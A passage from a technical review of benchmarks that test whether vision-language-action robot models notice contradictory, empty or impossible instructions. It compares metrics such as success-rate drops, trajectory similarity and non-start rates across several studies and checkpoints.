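π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of rollouts when the instruction contradicted itself, almost as often as with the valid instruction. The averages might suggest that the models are best at noticing physical impossibility. However, the families probably also differ in how much of the original sentence they keep. "Put the bowl on the plate without moving the bowl" contains the whole original instruction, while "put the cabinet inside the wine bottle" contains almost nothing that would lead a model to the original task. A model that understood neither sentence could still complete the original task more often with the one about the bowl. Hou and colleagues themselves treat the families as different kinds of stress and don't rank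 them by difficulty.

The amount of the original instruction left unchanged may also explain why these drops are so much larger than ICBench's. For π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, ΔSR on ConflictVLA-Bench is between 17.3 and 35.5 points, while average LGS on ICBench is between 1.3 and 7.0. ICBench changes as few words as possible, whereas ConflictVLA-Bench replaces objects and actions, sometimes several at once, and also includes the Long suite.

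### What a drop does not show

Suppose a model puts the black bowl on the plate in 95% of normal rollouts but in only 50% when the instruction names a white bowl. It may have detected that there is no white bowl and stopped. But the unfamiliar wording may also have disturbed its movements, or the new word may have directed it to another object. Or it may have reached for the black bowl as usual and missed. Each of these raises LGS by the same amount, but the tester hoped to see only stopping. For this reason, Hou and colleagues don't treat either ΔSR or FR as a score on its own.

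Rewording an instruction can greatly lower a model's success rate, even when the meaning stays the same. When Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenVLA paraphrases written by a language model, its success rate on the Spatial suite fell from 85.6% to 47.6% (*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*). If these paraphrases had been scored as contradictions, OpenVLA's LGS would have been 38.0, about twice the highest in ICBench. Replacing individual words lowered its success rate by 14.8 points, typos and odd capitalisation by 28.8, and restructuring sentences by 48.0.

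One of the researchers checked 240 of those paraphrases and judged that 78 changed the task. But the losses were similar without those 78, so bad paraphrases don't explain the result.

OpenVLA's ΔSR of 56.2, the largest in ConflictVLA-Bench, is therefore weak evidence that it is the best of the eight models at using language, since much of the drop could come from fragility. A tester can't subtract 38 from 56, because the two groups used different sentences and different sets of tasks, but the comparison shows how misleading a ranking by ΔSR could be.

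Li and colleagues also show that this fragility is separate from dependence on the instruction. They trained OpenVLA further on its original demonstrations, replacing the usual instructions with paraphrases. Afterwards, a paraphrase no longer reduced success on Spatial. But when they gave the model the instruction for a different task, it completed the original task in 2.8% of rollouts, compared with 2.4% before the extra training. The model still depended on the instruction about as much as before, but was less sensitive to its exact wording.

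For stronger models, the effect of wording depends heavily on the paraphrases. Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which were meant to keep every reference to an object intact, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by 10.4 points and π0.5's by 7.2, with no clear loss on the other suites. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 33 points on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of reworded Goal instructions that often renames the objects. *CoBoVLA* (2026), which proposes a model built to be less sensitive to wording, compares results from several other models and finds that those scoring 97 to 99% on Goal score 46 to 76% on LIBERO-Para. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports a similarly wide range, from 51.2 to 82.2%. Because the effect varies this much, no general figure for odd wording can be subtracted from LGS, and only a feasible twin of each contradiction gives the right comparison.

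A model can also get a high LGS by doing a different task. Jang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction on the Goal suite. The model completed the original task in 9.0% of rollouts, down from 96.0% with the normal instruction, so its LGS would be 87.0, close to a perfect score. But it completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 94.0% of rollouts. It most often put the bowl on the plate, which counted as the original task only in rollouts that began from that task's starting arrangements.

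The same can happen with instructions that name real objects and impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints completed some task in 61.0% and 73.0% of those rollouts. A tester can catch this on Goal by checking all ten goal predicates. The Object files don't describe the alternatives as separate tasks in the same scene, so the tester would have to add a predicate for each item that could end up in the basket.

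### What a small drop does not show

Zhang and colleagues infer from the low scores in ICBench that language "contributes minimally to action generation in these scenarios". But a model that follows whichever trained instruction is closest to the sentence it receives could also have an LGS of about zero, because "put the wine bottle on top of the green cabinet" still identifies the original task.

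Li and colleagues provide a good test of this. They kept each scene and its goal predicate but gave the model the instruction for another task in the same suite. Success then means that the model completed the original task without the right instruction. They define the language share as

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

The numerator is the LGS when the whole instruction is replaced, rather than a word or two. Dividing it by the model's normal success rate makes it easier to compare models of different skill. The table lists this share next to the average LGS across ICBench's four edits.

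| Model | Suite | Average LGS (points) | Language share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 1.9 | about 24 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 0.1 | 2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 1.9 | 100 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 0.4 | 27 |
| π0.5 | Object | 5.6 | 67 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 4.6 | 100 |

On Goal, neither model ever completed the original task when given another task's instruction. Yet ICBench's edits to the correct instruction lowered their success rates by less than five points on average. The claim that language contributes minimally is therefore wrong for these models on Goal. It fits OpenVLA-OFT on Object well, where the model fetched the original task's item 96% of the time even when the instruction named another. LGS is near zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

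The language share can also overstate how much success requires the right instruction, because a wrong instruction can draw the arm to another task, as it does when testers swap instructions on Goal. Li and colleagues therefore treat the share as an upper limit. On Goal, though, being drawn to the other task is itself a strong effect of language. The comparison also assumes that the two groups' checkpoints behave alike, which is plausible given their similar normal success rates but not certain.

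ICBench supports the narrower claim that its three models usually disregard a false colour or preposition when the rest of the instruction and the scene still fit the trained task. This is a serious failure in a robot that has to respect such details, but a model that fails this way may still rely heavily on the sentence as a whole.

How much one word matters also depends on the word. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions for moments taken from demonstrations of the Long suite and used activation patching to measure the effect inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model with the original instruction and again with the altered one, copied internal values from the original run into the altered run, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement. A large change means the copied values carried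 information that matters for the action.

In GR00T N1.7, naming an object absent from the scene had almost the same effect as replacing a noun with a synonym. Reversing a direction, for example from "the left plate" to "the right plate", had a much larger effect in the early layers. This suggests that a contradiction test that used only absent objects could make a model look less responsive to language than a test that also reversed directions.

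For most layers, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effect with a faster approximation, and they compared it with exact patching on a selection of layers. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (correlation 0.09), so the result for GR00T N1.7 is more reliable. They ran no rollouts, so the size of these effects can't be converted into percentage points of success rate.

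A small change in behaviour also doesn't show that the information was missing. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) held the scene and the robot's state fixed while changing either the name of the target or a spatial relation. The intended target was recoverable in 100% of the name changes and 95.8% of the relation changes, but OpenVLA's actions changed little, with sensitivities of 6.8% and 7.7% on their measure. LGS measures what affects the robot's behaviour, so it can't show what the network represents internally.

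Jin and colleagues measured the change in action for a fixed observation, but success depends on a whole rollout, where small differences in each movement could add up until the gripper misses its target. This could explain why they found such low sensitivities even though Li and colleagues found that OpenVLA needs the instruction for at least 97% of its success on every suite. If so, scoring whole rollouts detects an influence of the instruction that looks negligible when single actions are compared.

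### Scoring skill and target choice separately

To succeed, the robot must choose the right object and handle it properly. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, separated the two in a study of multi-object picking. A simulated table held an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction named one to grasp. The type of grasping movement never changed, so only the choice of target depended on the instruction.

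Each attempt was scored in three ways. "Success" means that the robot was holding the named object at the end. "Grasp-anything" means that it grasped any object at any point. "Reach" means that the gripper ended within five centimetres of the named object.

They also varied how predictable the objects' positions were. With small jitter, each object stayed within its own area of 4 by 6 centimetres, similar to LIBERO. The areas grew to 8 by 12 and then 12 by 16 centimetres, and in the fully random version an object could be anywhere on a 35-by-50-centimetre surface. They trained the models separately for each version and ran a hundred test episodes. In a further test with small jitter, they trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, with each object in three of five areas and then placed the objects in the two areas they had held back. All results are in per cent:

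| Model | Positions | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small jitter | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Fully random | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Fully random | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA | Object in a familiar area | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Object in a held-back area | 0 | 31 | 2 |

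The success rate alone would not have shown that SmolVLA's poor results with medium jitter and in the held-back areas had different causes. With medium jitter, it succeeded in only 37% of attempts but ended near the named object in 93%, so most of the failures came from the grasp, not from failing to follow the instruction. In the held-back areas, it still grasped something in 31% of attempts but almost never came near the named object.

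The high reach scores don't prove that SmolVLA could find the named object in the image. With jittered positions, an instruction shortcut would be enough to bring it to the right area. In the test with held-back areas, the same model couldn't find familiar objects in areas where it had seen other objects, which suggests that it largely relied on this shortcut.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to choose the right target. The results from the held-back areas support this better than those from the fully random positions. With a single object placed at random, and so nothing to choose between, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts and reached the object in 38%. Its performance was worse with several objects, but much of the difficulty was already present with one. The grasp-anything rate also depends partly on how crowded the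 table is. With fully random positions, it fell from 12% to 4% when the number of objects was reduced from five to two, probably because a badly aimed gripper had fewer chances to catch something.

A contradiction benchmark can use the same separation with a small change. If the instruction names a white bowl that doesn't exist, the tester can't measure whether the robot reached it, but can record whether the robot grasped anything, whether it grasped the original task's object, and which task, if any, it completed. The tester needs the same records from normal rollouts to show how often the model drops or misses objects when the instruction is sound.

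Suppose two models each complete the original task in 95% of normal rollouts and in 20% when the instruction specifies a white bowl. Both have an LGS of 75. The first model grasps the black bowl in nine out of ten contradictory rollouts and usually drops it on the way to the plate, so it is still attempting the original task. The second grasps nothing in eight out of ten. It may be holding still, or it may be closing its gripper beside the bowl every time, and we can't tell which from a record of grasps.

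## Scoring by how the robot moves and whether it starts

A tester has to record the gripper's path to tell an arm that holds still from one that closes its gripper a few centimetres from the bowl. This takes no extra rollouts, because the simulator provides the gripper's position after every action. The tester also has to decide how closely a path must match the normal one to count as an attempt at the original task, which is harder.

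### ConflictVLA-Bench's measures of movement

Hou and colleagues also use their matched pairs of rollouts to compare movement. In the formulas below, a plus marks the valid rollout and a minus marks the contradictory one. The example numbers are invented.

The target approach ratio (TAR) compares how far the gripper advances towards the object it has to move in the original task. If d(t) is the distance between gripper and object after t actions, the approach A is the starting distance minus the smallest distance the gripper reaches:

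A = d(0) − min d(t)

TAR = A⁻ / A⁺, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose the gripper starts 30 cm from the bowl. In the valid rollout it gets within 2 cm, so A⁺ is 28 cm. In the contradictory rollout it gets no closer than 9 cm, so A⁻ is 21 cm and TAR is 75%. If the task involves moving two objects, d(t) is the distance to the nearer one.

Trajectory similarity (TS) compares the whole paths. Comparing the two positions after each action would penalise an arm that follows the same path slightly more slowly, so Hou and colleagues use dynamic time warping. This method pairs each position on either path with one or more positions on the other, keeps the pairs in order, and minimises the total distance between paired positions.

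For example, suppose the gripper moves along a straight line and these are its positions in centimetres:

- valid: 0, 5, 10, 15
- contradictory: 0, 5, 5, 10, 20

The second arm pauses at 5 and overshoots at the end. The method pairs both of its 5s with the single 5 on the valid path, so the pause costs nothing. The only remaining distance is the 5 cm between the final positions. With D for the total distance and L for the number of pairs, the score is

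TS = exp(−D / (σL)), where σ = 10 cm

Here D is 5 cm and L is 5, so the average distance is 1 cm and TS is 90%. TS would be 82% for an average of 2 cm, 61% for 5 cm, and 37% for 10 cm. Hou and colleagues also calculate an early similarity in the same way, using only the starting position and the positions after the first twenty actions.

Action magnitude suppression (AMS) measures whether the model's movement commands become weaker. Each action has six numbers for shifting and turning the gripper. Hou and colleagues divide each number by its typical size in the valid rollout (its root mean square), so that a small turn can count as much as a large shift. The intensity of an action is the length of the resulting vector, and I is the average intensity over the rollout:

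AMS = 1 − I⁻ / I⁺, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose every action in the valid rollout shifts the gripper by 0.6 and turns it by 0.06, and the other four numbers are zero. After the division, both become 1, so each action has an intensity of √2, or about 1.41. If the arm makes the same movements for half of the contradictory rollout and then stops, its average intensity is 0.71 and AMS is 50%. An arm that made movements half as large throughout would also get 50%, and one that never moved would get 100%.

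### Failed Persistence

A robot can fail the original task while still visibly pursuing it. Hou and colleagues call this Failed Persistence. To look for it, they select the pairs in which the model completed the valid task but not the contradictory one. The table gives the averages for those failures, in per cent. The last column is calculated from their figures for the failures and for all pairs.

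| Model | TAR | Early similarity | Whole-path similarity | AMS | Early similarity in all other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.7 | 76.1 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 82 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.0 | 69.4 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 96 |
| π0 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 34.9 | 13.3 | 90 |
| π0-FAST | 74.1 | 84.5 | 38.7 | 17.8 | 92 |
| π0.5 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 92 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 19.9 | 92 |
| VLA-JEPA | 67.4 | 73.4 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 94 |
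| UniVLA | 70.2 | 80.6 | 40.6 | 20.1 | 92 |

The AMS column is the clearest evidence that most of these failures weren't refusals. An arm that holds still from the start scores close to 100%, and no rollout can score below zero, so the share of failures in which the arm held still can't be much larger than the average AMS. That average is 13.3% for π0 and 37.0% for OpenVLA. The true shares are probably much smaller, because rollouts in which the arm only slows down also raise the average.

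The average approach ratios, from 58.6% to 74.1%, combine rollouts with widely varying behaviour. For every model, at least a quarter of the failures had a TAR of about 90% or more, which in the bowl example would bring the gripper to within 5 cm of the bowl. These rollouts are the best candidates for Failed Persistence. In others, the arm stayed well away from the object, and Hou and colleagues say the term doesn't fit every failure.

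They suggest that the models may begin the familiar task as usual and drift from it later, while locating the object, grasping it or controlling the arm. The last column supports this for OpenVLA and π0-FAST, whose failures started almost as normally as their other rollouts. It fits OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 less well, because their failures averaged 69.4% and 65.3% early similarity, compared with 96% and 92% in the other pairs. The typical failure was therefore already different within the first twenty actions. The contradictory sentence had evidently changed the movement early, though not necessarily because the model had noticed the contradiction.

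### What an unrelated task would score

The two rollouts in a pair start from the same pose, which guarantees some early similarity, so scores of 65% to 85% are less impressive than they sound. If two arms head for different objects and separate steadily until they are 10 cm apart after twenty actions, their average distance is 5 cm and their early similarity is at least 61%. Dynamic time warping can raise this figure but not lower it. If they end up 8.5 cm apart, the score is at least 65%, which is π0.5's average.

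Even an arm that stays still gets a fairly high score. If the normal arm travels 15 cm in a straight line in twenty actions, the still arm's early similarity is at least 47%. It could be as high as 68%, because several pairings have the same total distance and the score depends on which one the software picks. π0-FAST's 84.5% is harder to explain by a still arm, because two arms that separate steadily and get that score would be only about 3.4 cm apart after twenty actions.

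The lower similarity of the whole paths is also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues note that early similarity is higher than whole-path similarity for every model, and they describe the contradictory rollouts as resembling the normal ones at first and diverging later. But any two paths that start together and then separate show this pattern, even if they come from unrelated tasks. A failed rollout also continues to the step limit after the valid one has ended, so dynamic time warping has to match all the extra positions to positions on the shorter path.

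The paper by Hou and colleagues lacks two baselines. One would compare rollouts of different tasks, to show how similar the paths look when the robot is doing something else. The other would compare two rollouts of the same task with different random seeds, to show how similar the paths look when the instruction hasn't changed. The first would require no new rollouts on the Goal suite, because Hou and colleagues already have valid rollouts of ten tasks in one scene. They could compare the path for turning on the stove with the path for putting the bowl on the plate, for example. They say their project page provides the experimental data, and if that includes the gripper's positions, anyone could do the calculation.

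Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, give some idea of what it would show. They studied what π0 and π0.5 do when the instruction changes mid-rollout. In one experiment, the robot had to fetch one of two identical bowls, from either the stove or the cabinet. They trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the models' internal image features, computed without the instruction. After ten steps, the classifier was right 96% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5. On Goal, which has ten tasks, it was right 69% of the time for π0 and 84% for π0.5 after twenty steps.

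Twenty actions are therefore usually enough to show where the arm is going, though the gripper typically closed on the bowl only after 37 to 51 steps. But a classifier can use a difference of one centimetre, which lowers TS by only about ten points.

The size of the difference also depends on the tasks. With the two bowls, the gripper was typically about 20 cm from the usual approach to the other bowl when the instruction changed, 12 to 42 steps into the rollout. But on Goal, the early routes to the wine bottle and the bowl overlap. When Li, Liu and colleagues switched the instruction from the bottle to the bowl at step 20, their software classified the arm as already on course for the bowl in 14 of 16 trials. An early similarity of 80% might be strong evidence in one scene and no evidence in another, so a tester would need a separate baseline for each pair of tasks.

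Jang and colleagues provide the other kind of baseline for a different measure of movement, which compares the first chunk of actions that the model outputs, before the arm has moved. For each of fifty starting arrangements on Goal, they gave the model the same instruction ten times with different random noise. They set a threshold so that 95% of the distances between the resulting chunks fell below it. When the instructions were for two different tasks, the distance fell below the threshold in only 5.7% of comparisons for π0.5, 0.04% for Fast-WAM, and 11.1% and 1.1% for two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints. SmolVLA had the highest share, at 25.0%.

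The first chunk thus usually shows which task the model has begun, provided the tester knows how much the chunks vary by chance. Later chunks are much less informative. By step 75, 94.6% of the comparisons for one GR00T checkpoint fell below the threshold, so the model would have made nearly the same movements whichever of the ten instructions it received. *DeRail* (2026), another study of instructions that change during a task, shows the same effect in two example states. In one, the model's predicted actions under four different instructions were almost the same, and in the other they pointed in clearly different directions.

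The first twenty actions are a sensible place to look for an effect of the instruction, because once the gripper is close to an object, its movement mostly reflects what the robot has already started doing. The weakness of early similarity is that it uses a fixed 10 cm scale and gives nothing to compare the scores against.

### A measure with a known chance level

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, avoid the problem by asking a question with two possible answers. They tested five VLAs on simulated tasks with a WidowX arm. When an attempt failed, a vision-language model used the video to write a correction of one or two sentences, for example to move the gripper further left, and a reversed version of it. They then repeated the attempt from the same start with each version and checked whether the path under the original correction lay further in the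 direction it specified than the path under the reversed one.

A model that ignored the correction would pass this test half the time. The released checkpoints passed in about 53% of episodes. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned the models on instructions that describe the movement in each part of a demonstration, the rate rose to about 84%. The success rates barely reflected this improvement. Across the five fine-tuned models, 12.1% of the failed episodes succeeded when repeated with the right correction, and 9.6% succeeded with the reversed one.

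A similar test would work for some contradictions. Suppose the original instruction is to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, and the contradictory one says "under". The tester could check whether the gripper stays lower than in the valid rollout. If the word has no effect, the gripper should stay lower in about half of the pairs. A clearly higher rate would show that "under" influenced the movement, even if the bottle still ended up on top. The method doesn't suit an instruction to fetch a white bowl, because "white" doesn't imply a direction of movement.

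### Limits of target approach and suppression

Like early similarity, TAR needs a comparison with an unrelated task. In the earlier example, the gripper started 30 cm from the bowl and normally got within 2 cm. If a wine bottle stands 10 cm from the bowl and the arm goes to the bottle instead, TAR can still be (30 − 10) / 28, or 71%, which is about the average TAR for failed rollouts in ConflictVLA-Bench. TAR also uses the gripper's closest approach in the whole rollout, and failed rollouts usually last longer, so a wandering arm has more chances to pass near the bowl.

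A model that moves the gripper straight to the bowl may be using one of the shortcuts that Zhang, Li and colleagues found instead of locating the bowl in the image. In an unchanged scene, both lead the gripper to the same place, so TAR is high in either case. A high TAR therefore isn't evidence that the model recognised the bowl, though this matters little if the tester only wants to know whether the robot is still pursuing the original task.

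Small average AMS values can come from random variation, because the formula sets negative values to zero. Suppose one contradictory rollout is 10% less intense than its valid counterpart and another is 10% more intense. Their AMS values are 10% and 0%, which average 5% even though there was no overall change. OpenVLA-OFT's average AMS of 6.7% over all pairs may therefore reflect only random variation.

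A larger AMS indicates weaker commands, but not why they weakened. When *DeRail* replaced the camera images with a constant average image and left the instruction unchanged, some models moved erratically, some repeated nearly the same movement, and some moved much less. The smaller movements can't have been refusals, since nothing was wrong with the instruction. A high AMS under a contradictory instruction could likewise mean that unfamiliar wording disrupted the model.

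### Checking all ten tasks after every step

Jang and colleagues test whether the arm starts moving at all when it has no usable instruction, rather than comparing its path with a normal rollout. This standard is simpler because an arm with nothing to do should stay still.

The experiment uses twenty starting arrangements from each of the ten tasks in the Goal suite, 200 in total. The objects settle for ten steps, and the robot then has 300 steps to act. After each of those steps, the software checks the goal predicates of all ten tasks, none of which is true at the start. Every instruction is tested with the same arrangements and random seeds.

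Each rollout falls into one of four categories:

| Category | Completes one of the ten tasks? | Touches an object or fixture? | Moves 5 cm or more? | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Yes | Usually | Usually | The arm puts the bowl on the plate |
| Attempt | No | Yes | Usually | The arm knocks over the wine bottle |
| Non-contact motion | No | No | Yes | The arm sweeps over the table |
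| Non-start | No | No | No | The arm stays where it is |

The software measures how far the gripper moves from its position after the objects have settled, and compares the largest distance in the rollout with the 5 cm limit. An arm that a controller holds in place drifts by a few millimetres at most over 300 steps, while an arm that reaches for an object travels tens of centimetres, so the limit lies well between the two. The software counts contact when the gripper's fingers touch any of the four movable objects, the cabinet, the stove or the wine rack. Touching the table doesn't count.

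Jang and colleagues tested six checkpoints. Two were versions of GR00T N1.7, one from Nvidia and one they had fine-tuned themselves. The others were π0.5, SmolVLA, Fast-WAM and Evo-1, another small VLA. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which each checkpoint completed the original task when given the normal instruction, and the percentage in which it completed any of the ten tasks when given three instructions that don't specify a task.

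| Checkpoint | Normal instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" | Most frequent task with the empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, their own | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 | Wine bottle on the rack |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 | Bowl on top of the cabinet |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Turn on the stove |
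| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 | Bowl on the plate |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 | Bowl on the plate |

No checkpoint held still in any rollout under these instructions. With an empty instruction, five of the six completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of rollouts. The standard LIBERO score for the same rollouts would have been between 2.5% and 9.0%.

The completion rates are a lower limit on how often these robots rearrange a scene without being asked to. With an empty instruction, Fast-WAM completed a task in only 30.5% of rollouts, but in every rollout the first object it touched was the bowl or the cream cheese. Putting the cream cheese on the stove, for example, would count as an attempt rather than a completion, because it isn't one of the ten tasks.

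All six checkpoints faced the same 200 arrangements but favoured different tasks, so the scene alone doesn't determine what a robot does without an instruction. Chance also has a large influence. The GR00T checkpoints had the same outcome from the same starting arrangement in only 47% to 65% of cases when run with two different seeds. A single rollout with an empty instruction, or a video of one, is therefore weak evidence about a model.

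### When the instruction asks for something impossible

The empty instruction tests what a robot does by default. Instructions to do something impossible are closer to those in the contradiction benchmarks. Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints six such instructions, including "wash the plate in the sink" and "cut the cream cheese in half". Neither checkpoint held still in any of its 200 rollouts. Of the completion rates given earlier, 61.0% is for their own checkpoint and 73.0% is for Nvidia's.

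Nvidia's checkpoint had completed a task in only 43.5% of rollouts with an empty instruction, so it did more when given an impossible request than when given none. Some words in the impossible requests also appear in its training instructions, and may have been enough to trigger a familiar task. The checkpoint does use its instructions, since it almost always completes a different task in the same scene when asked. But the instruction only affects which task it does, and nothing in the wording of the impossible requests kept it from starting.

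The same happened when Jang and colleagues gave their own checkpoint requests involving missing objects, such as "open the refrigerator door". The robot completed a task in 63.5% of those rollouts, compared with 63.0% for the empty instruction, and it always moved.

One of the six requests, to throw the bowl at the wall, may be possible for a real robot arm, so holding still isn't clearly the only right response to it. This doesn't affect the completion rates, because none of the six requests is for any of the ten tasks, so an arm that puts the bowl on the plate is wrong in every case.

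*DeRail* replaced the task instruction on LIBERO with "remain still". The models often still made recognisable attempts at the task, with success rates well above zero. The study doesn't report how often the arm stayed in place, so the result can't be compared directly with a non-start rate. It does show that an ordinary English command to stop has little effect on a model that has learned only to act.

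### Not finishing, not touching and not starting

SmolVLA's results show why a tester needs to measure these separately. With an empty instruction, it completed a task in only 2.5% of rollouts, which makes it look like the safest of the six. But its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 rollouts. With the instruction "do something", it completed nothing and touched nothing in 153 rollouts. A tester who recorded only completions and contacts would have counted those as refusals, but the arm moved at least 5 cm in all of them and typically got 42 cm away from where it started.

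A robot may fail to finish because it is clumsy. SmolVLA was also the weakest model with normal instructions, at 75.5%, so its low completion rate may partly reflect poor skill. When nobody asked for the bottle to move, a failed attempt can do more damage than a successful one, for example if the robot drops the bottle on the way to the rack.

An arm that moves without touching any object can still hit a person reaching across the table. The simulation has no people in it, so whether the arm touches anything depends on where the objects happen to be. Only a non-start shows that the robot didn't act, which is the result to look for when an instruction gives it nothing to do.

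If the robot doesn't start, the model may have detected that the instruction was impossible, or it may produce only very small movements for any unfamiliar sentence. Testing it on a feasible instruction with similar wording would help to distinguish between these explanations.

For slow movements, the result of applying the 5 cm limit also depends on the length of the rollout. An arm that creeps by a fifth of a millimetre per step would cover 6 cm in 300 steps and count as having moved, but it would cover only 3 cm in 150 steps and count as still. Jang and colleagues saw this kind of drift in models they had trained to hold still. Reporting the largest distance travelled along with the category lets readers distinguish a drifting arm from one that reached for the stove.

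The 5 cm rule works in any scene, but the count of completed tasks is most informative when several tasks share the same scene. Jang and colleagues used only the Goal scene, in simulation, and their results for impossible requests come from two checkpoints with the same architecture.

They also recommend reporting the exact text that reaches the model, because some software changes the instruction first. In Hugging Face's library, the code for GR00T N1.7 replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." A tester who left the instruction empty would be measuring how the robot responds to an order to act.

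## Making results comparable across model architectures

Software that rewrites an empty instruction changes a model's score even though the model stays the same. Many other settings can do this too, and if two models differ in both settings and architecture, a tester can't tell which caused the difference in their scores. The main studies use different settings or don't report them. The last column covers the study by Jang and colleagues of whether robots start moving without a usable instruction.

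| Setting | ICBench | ConflictVLA-Bench | LIBERO-CF | Non-start study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Model names only | Released LIBERO checkpoints | Official LIBERO checkpoints, except for X-VLA | Repositories listed, most with the revision |
| Movements per model call | Not stated | Each model's own setting | Not stated | 8 for every model |
| Rollouts per task and instruction | 50 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
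| What compared rollouts share | The scene | Task, start and prompt type | The scene layout | Start, fixtures, noise seed and GPU |
| Step limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 300 |
| Measure of uncertainty | None | None | None | Intervals and paired tests |

### One architecture, several checkpoints

Two checkpoints of the same architecture can differ more than two architectures do. For example, Xie and Alanwar found that, without a usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT scored about 20 points higher on Spatial after training on all four suites than after training on Spatial alone. The four-suite checkpoint would probably also complete the original task more often when given a contradictory instruction, which would lower its LGS (the normal success rate minus the rate under contradiction).

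The choice of fine-tuning data can matter even more. For *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes and fine-tuned five models on them. On the easiest of their five test levels, where objects move only slightly from their training positions, success rates ranged from 29.0% for OpenVLA-OFT to 65.2% for π0.5. When OpenVLA-OFT was instead fine-tuned on more than 20,000 trajectories from LIBERO-Plus, its success rate was 0.9%. Changing the data for this one model changed its success rate by 28 points, compared with a gap of 36 points between the best and worst models trained on the same data. The LIBERO-X tests resemble the LIBERO-X training set, which favours models trained on it, but the same is true of LIBERO.

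Training every model on the same demonstrations is the cleanest way to compare architectures, although the models still differ in their earlier training. It doesn't guarantee a good contradiction test. The instructions in LIBERO-X are all feasible. If a tester added contradictory ones to the easiest level, LGS could be at most 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 65 for π0.5. By the fourth level, which adds rearranged scenes and unfamiliar objects, the two models succeed in only 6.4% and 24.1% of rollouts, which leaves little room for contradictions to lower their success rates.

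Even the random seed used in training can affect results. Jang and colleagues trained three copies of a GR00T checkpoint to hold still when they had no task, changing only the seed. Depending on the input, one copy held still in 87.5 to 100% of rollouts, another in 25.0 to 81.0%, and the third in 1.0 to 57.0%. A tester who had trained only one copy could have reported that the method worked or that it failed, depending on the seed.

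ConflictVLA-Bench has one checkpoint for each of its eight models, which is too few to compare types of architecture. Among the three models that output continuous actions, original-task success drops by 17.3 to 35.5 points. The drops for the two world models and GR00T N1.7 fall within that range, at 24.6 to 29.9 points. The two models that output actions as tokens have larger drops, 38.6 and 56.2 points, but they also have the lowest success rates with valid instructions, so their sensitivity may come from weaker training rather than the use of tokens.

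### Text, cameras and replanning

Many models place the instruction inside a fixed template. Changes to the template can be mistaken for effects of the instruction, especially in a model like OpenVLA, which lost 28.8 points on one suite because of typos and odd capitalisation. The template also affects the no-instruction control. To train image-only versions of their models, Fang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction within its usual prompt, but removed the language tokens from π0 and π0.5. The "no instruction" input therefore differed between architectures. Testers can't always avoid this, but they can report the text each model received.

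The cameras affect both how well a model performs and whether the contradiction is visible in its images. If the instruction is to put a bottle under a cabinet, one camera may show no gap there while another cuts off the cabinet's lower edge. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about 62 points on average when LIBERO-Plus moved the camera. Image size, cropping and orientation should match each checkpoint's training data, so they can't always be identical across models. Jang and colleagues run all their checkpoints through one piece of software that sets the image orientation and gripper convention for each.

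Models also differ in how many movements they carry out before processing new images. The checkpoints' public settings use 1 for SmolVLA, 10 for π0.5, 14 for Evo-1, 16 for GR00T N1.7 and 32 for Fast-WAM. This could affect how a model responds to contradictory instructions, because the instruction has the most influence at the start of a rollout. A model that carries out 32 movements from its first prediction is already committed to a target before it processes new images. One that makes a new prediction after every movement has many chances to change targets, but it may also switch back and forth between two.

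Jang and colleagues had every model carry out eight movements per call. This makes the comparison more uniform, but the models' developers didn't choose that setting, and it may partly explain why SmolVLA completed only 75.5% of its normal tasks. Hou and colleagues kept each model's own settings in ConflictVLA-Bench, which is better for predicting what a user would see but makes it harder to isolate the effect of the architecture. A tester with enough computing time could try both approaches on a sample of tasks and check whether the models' ranking changes.

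### Starts, noise and time

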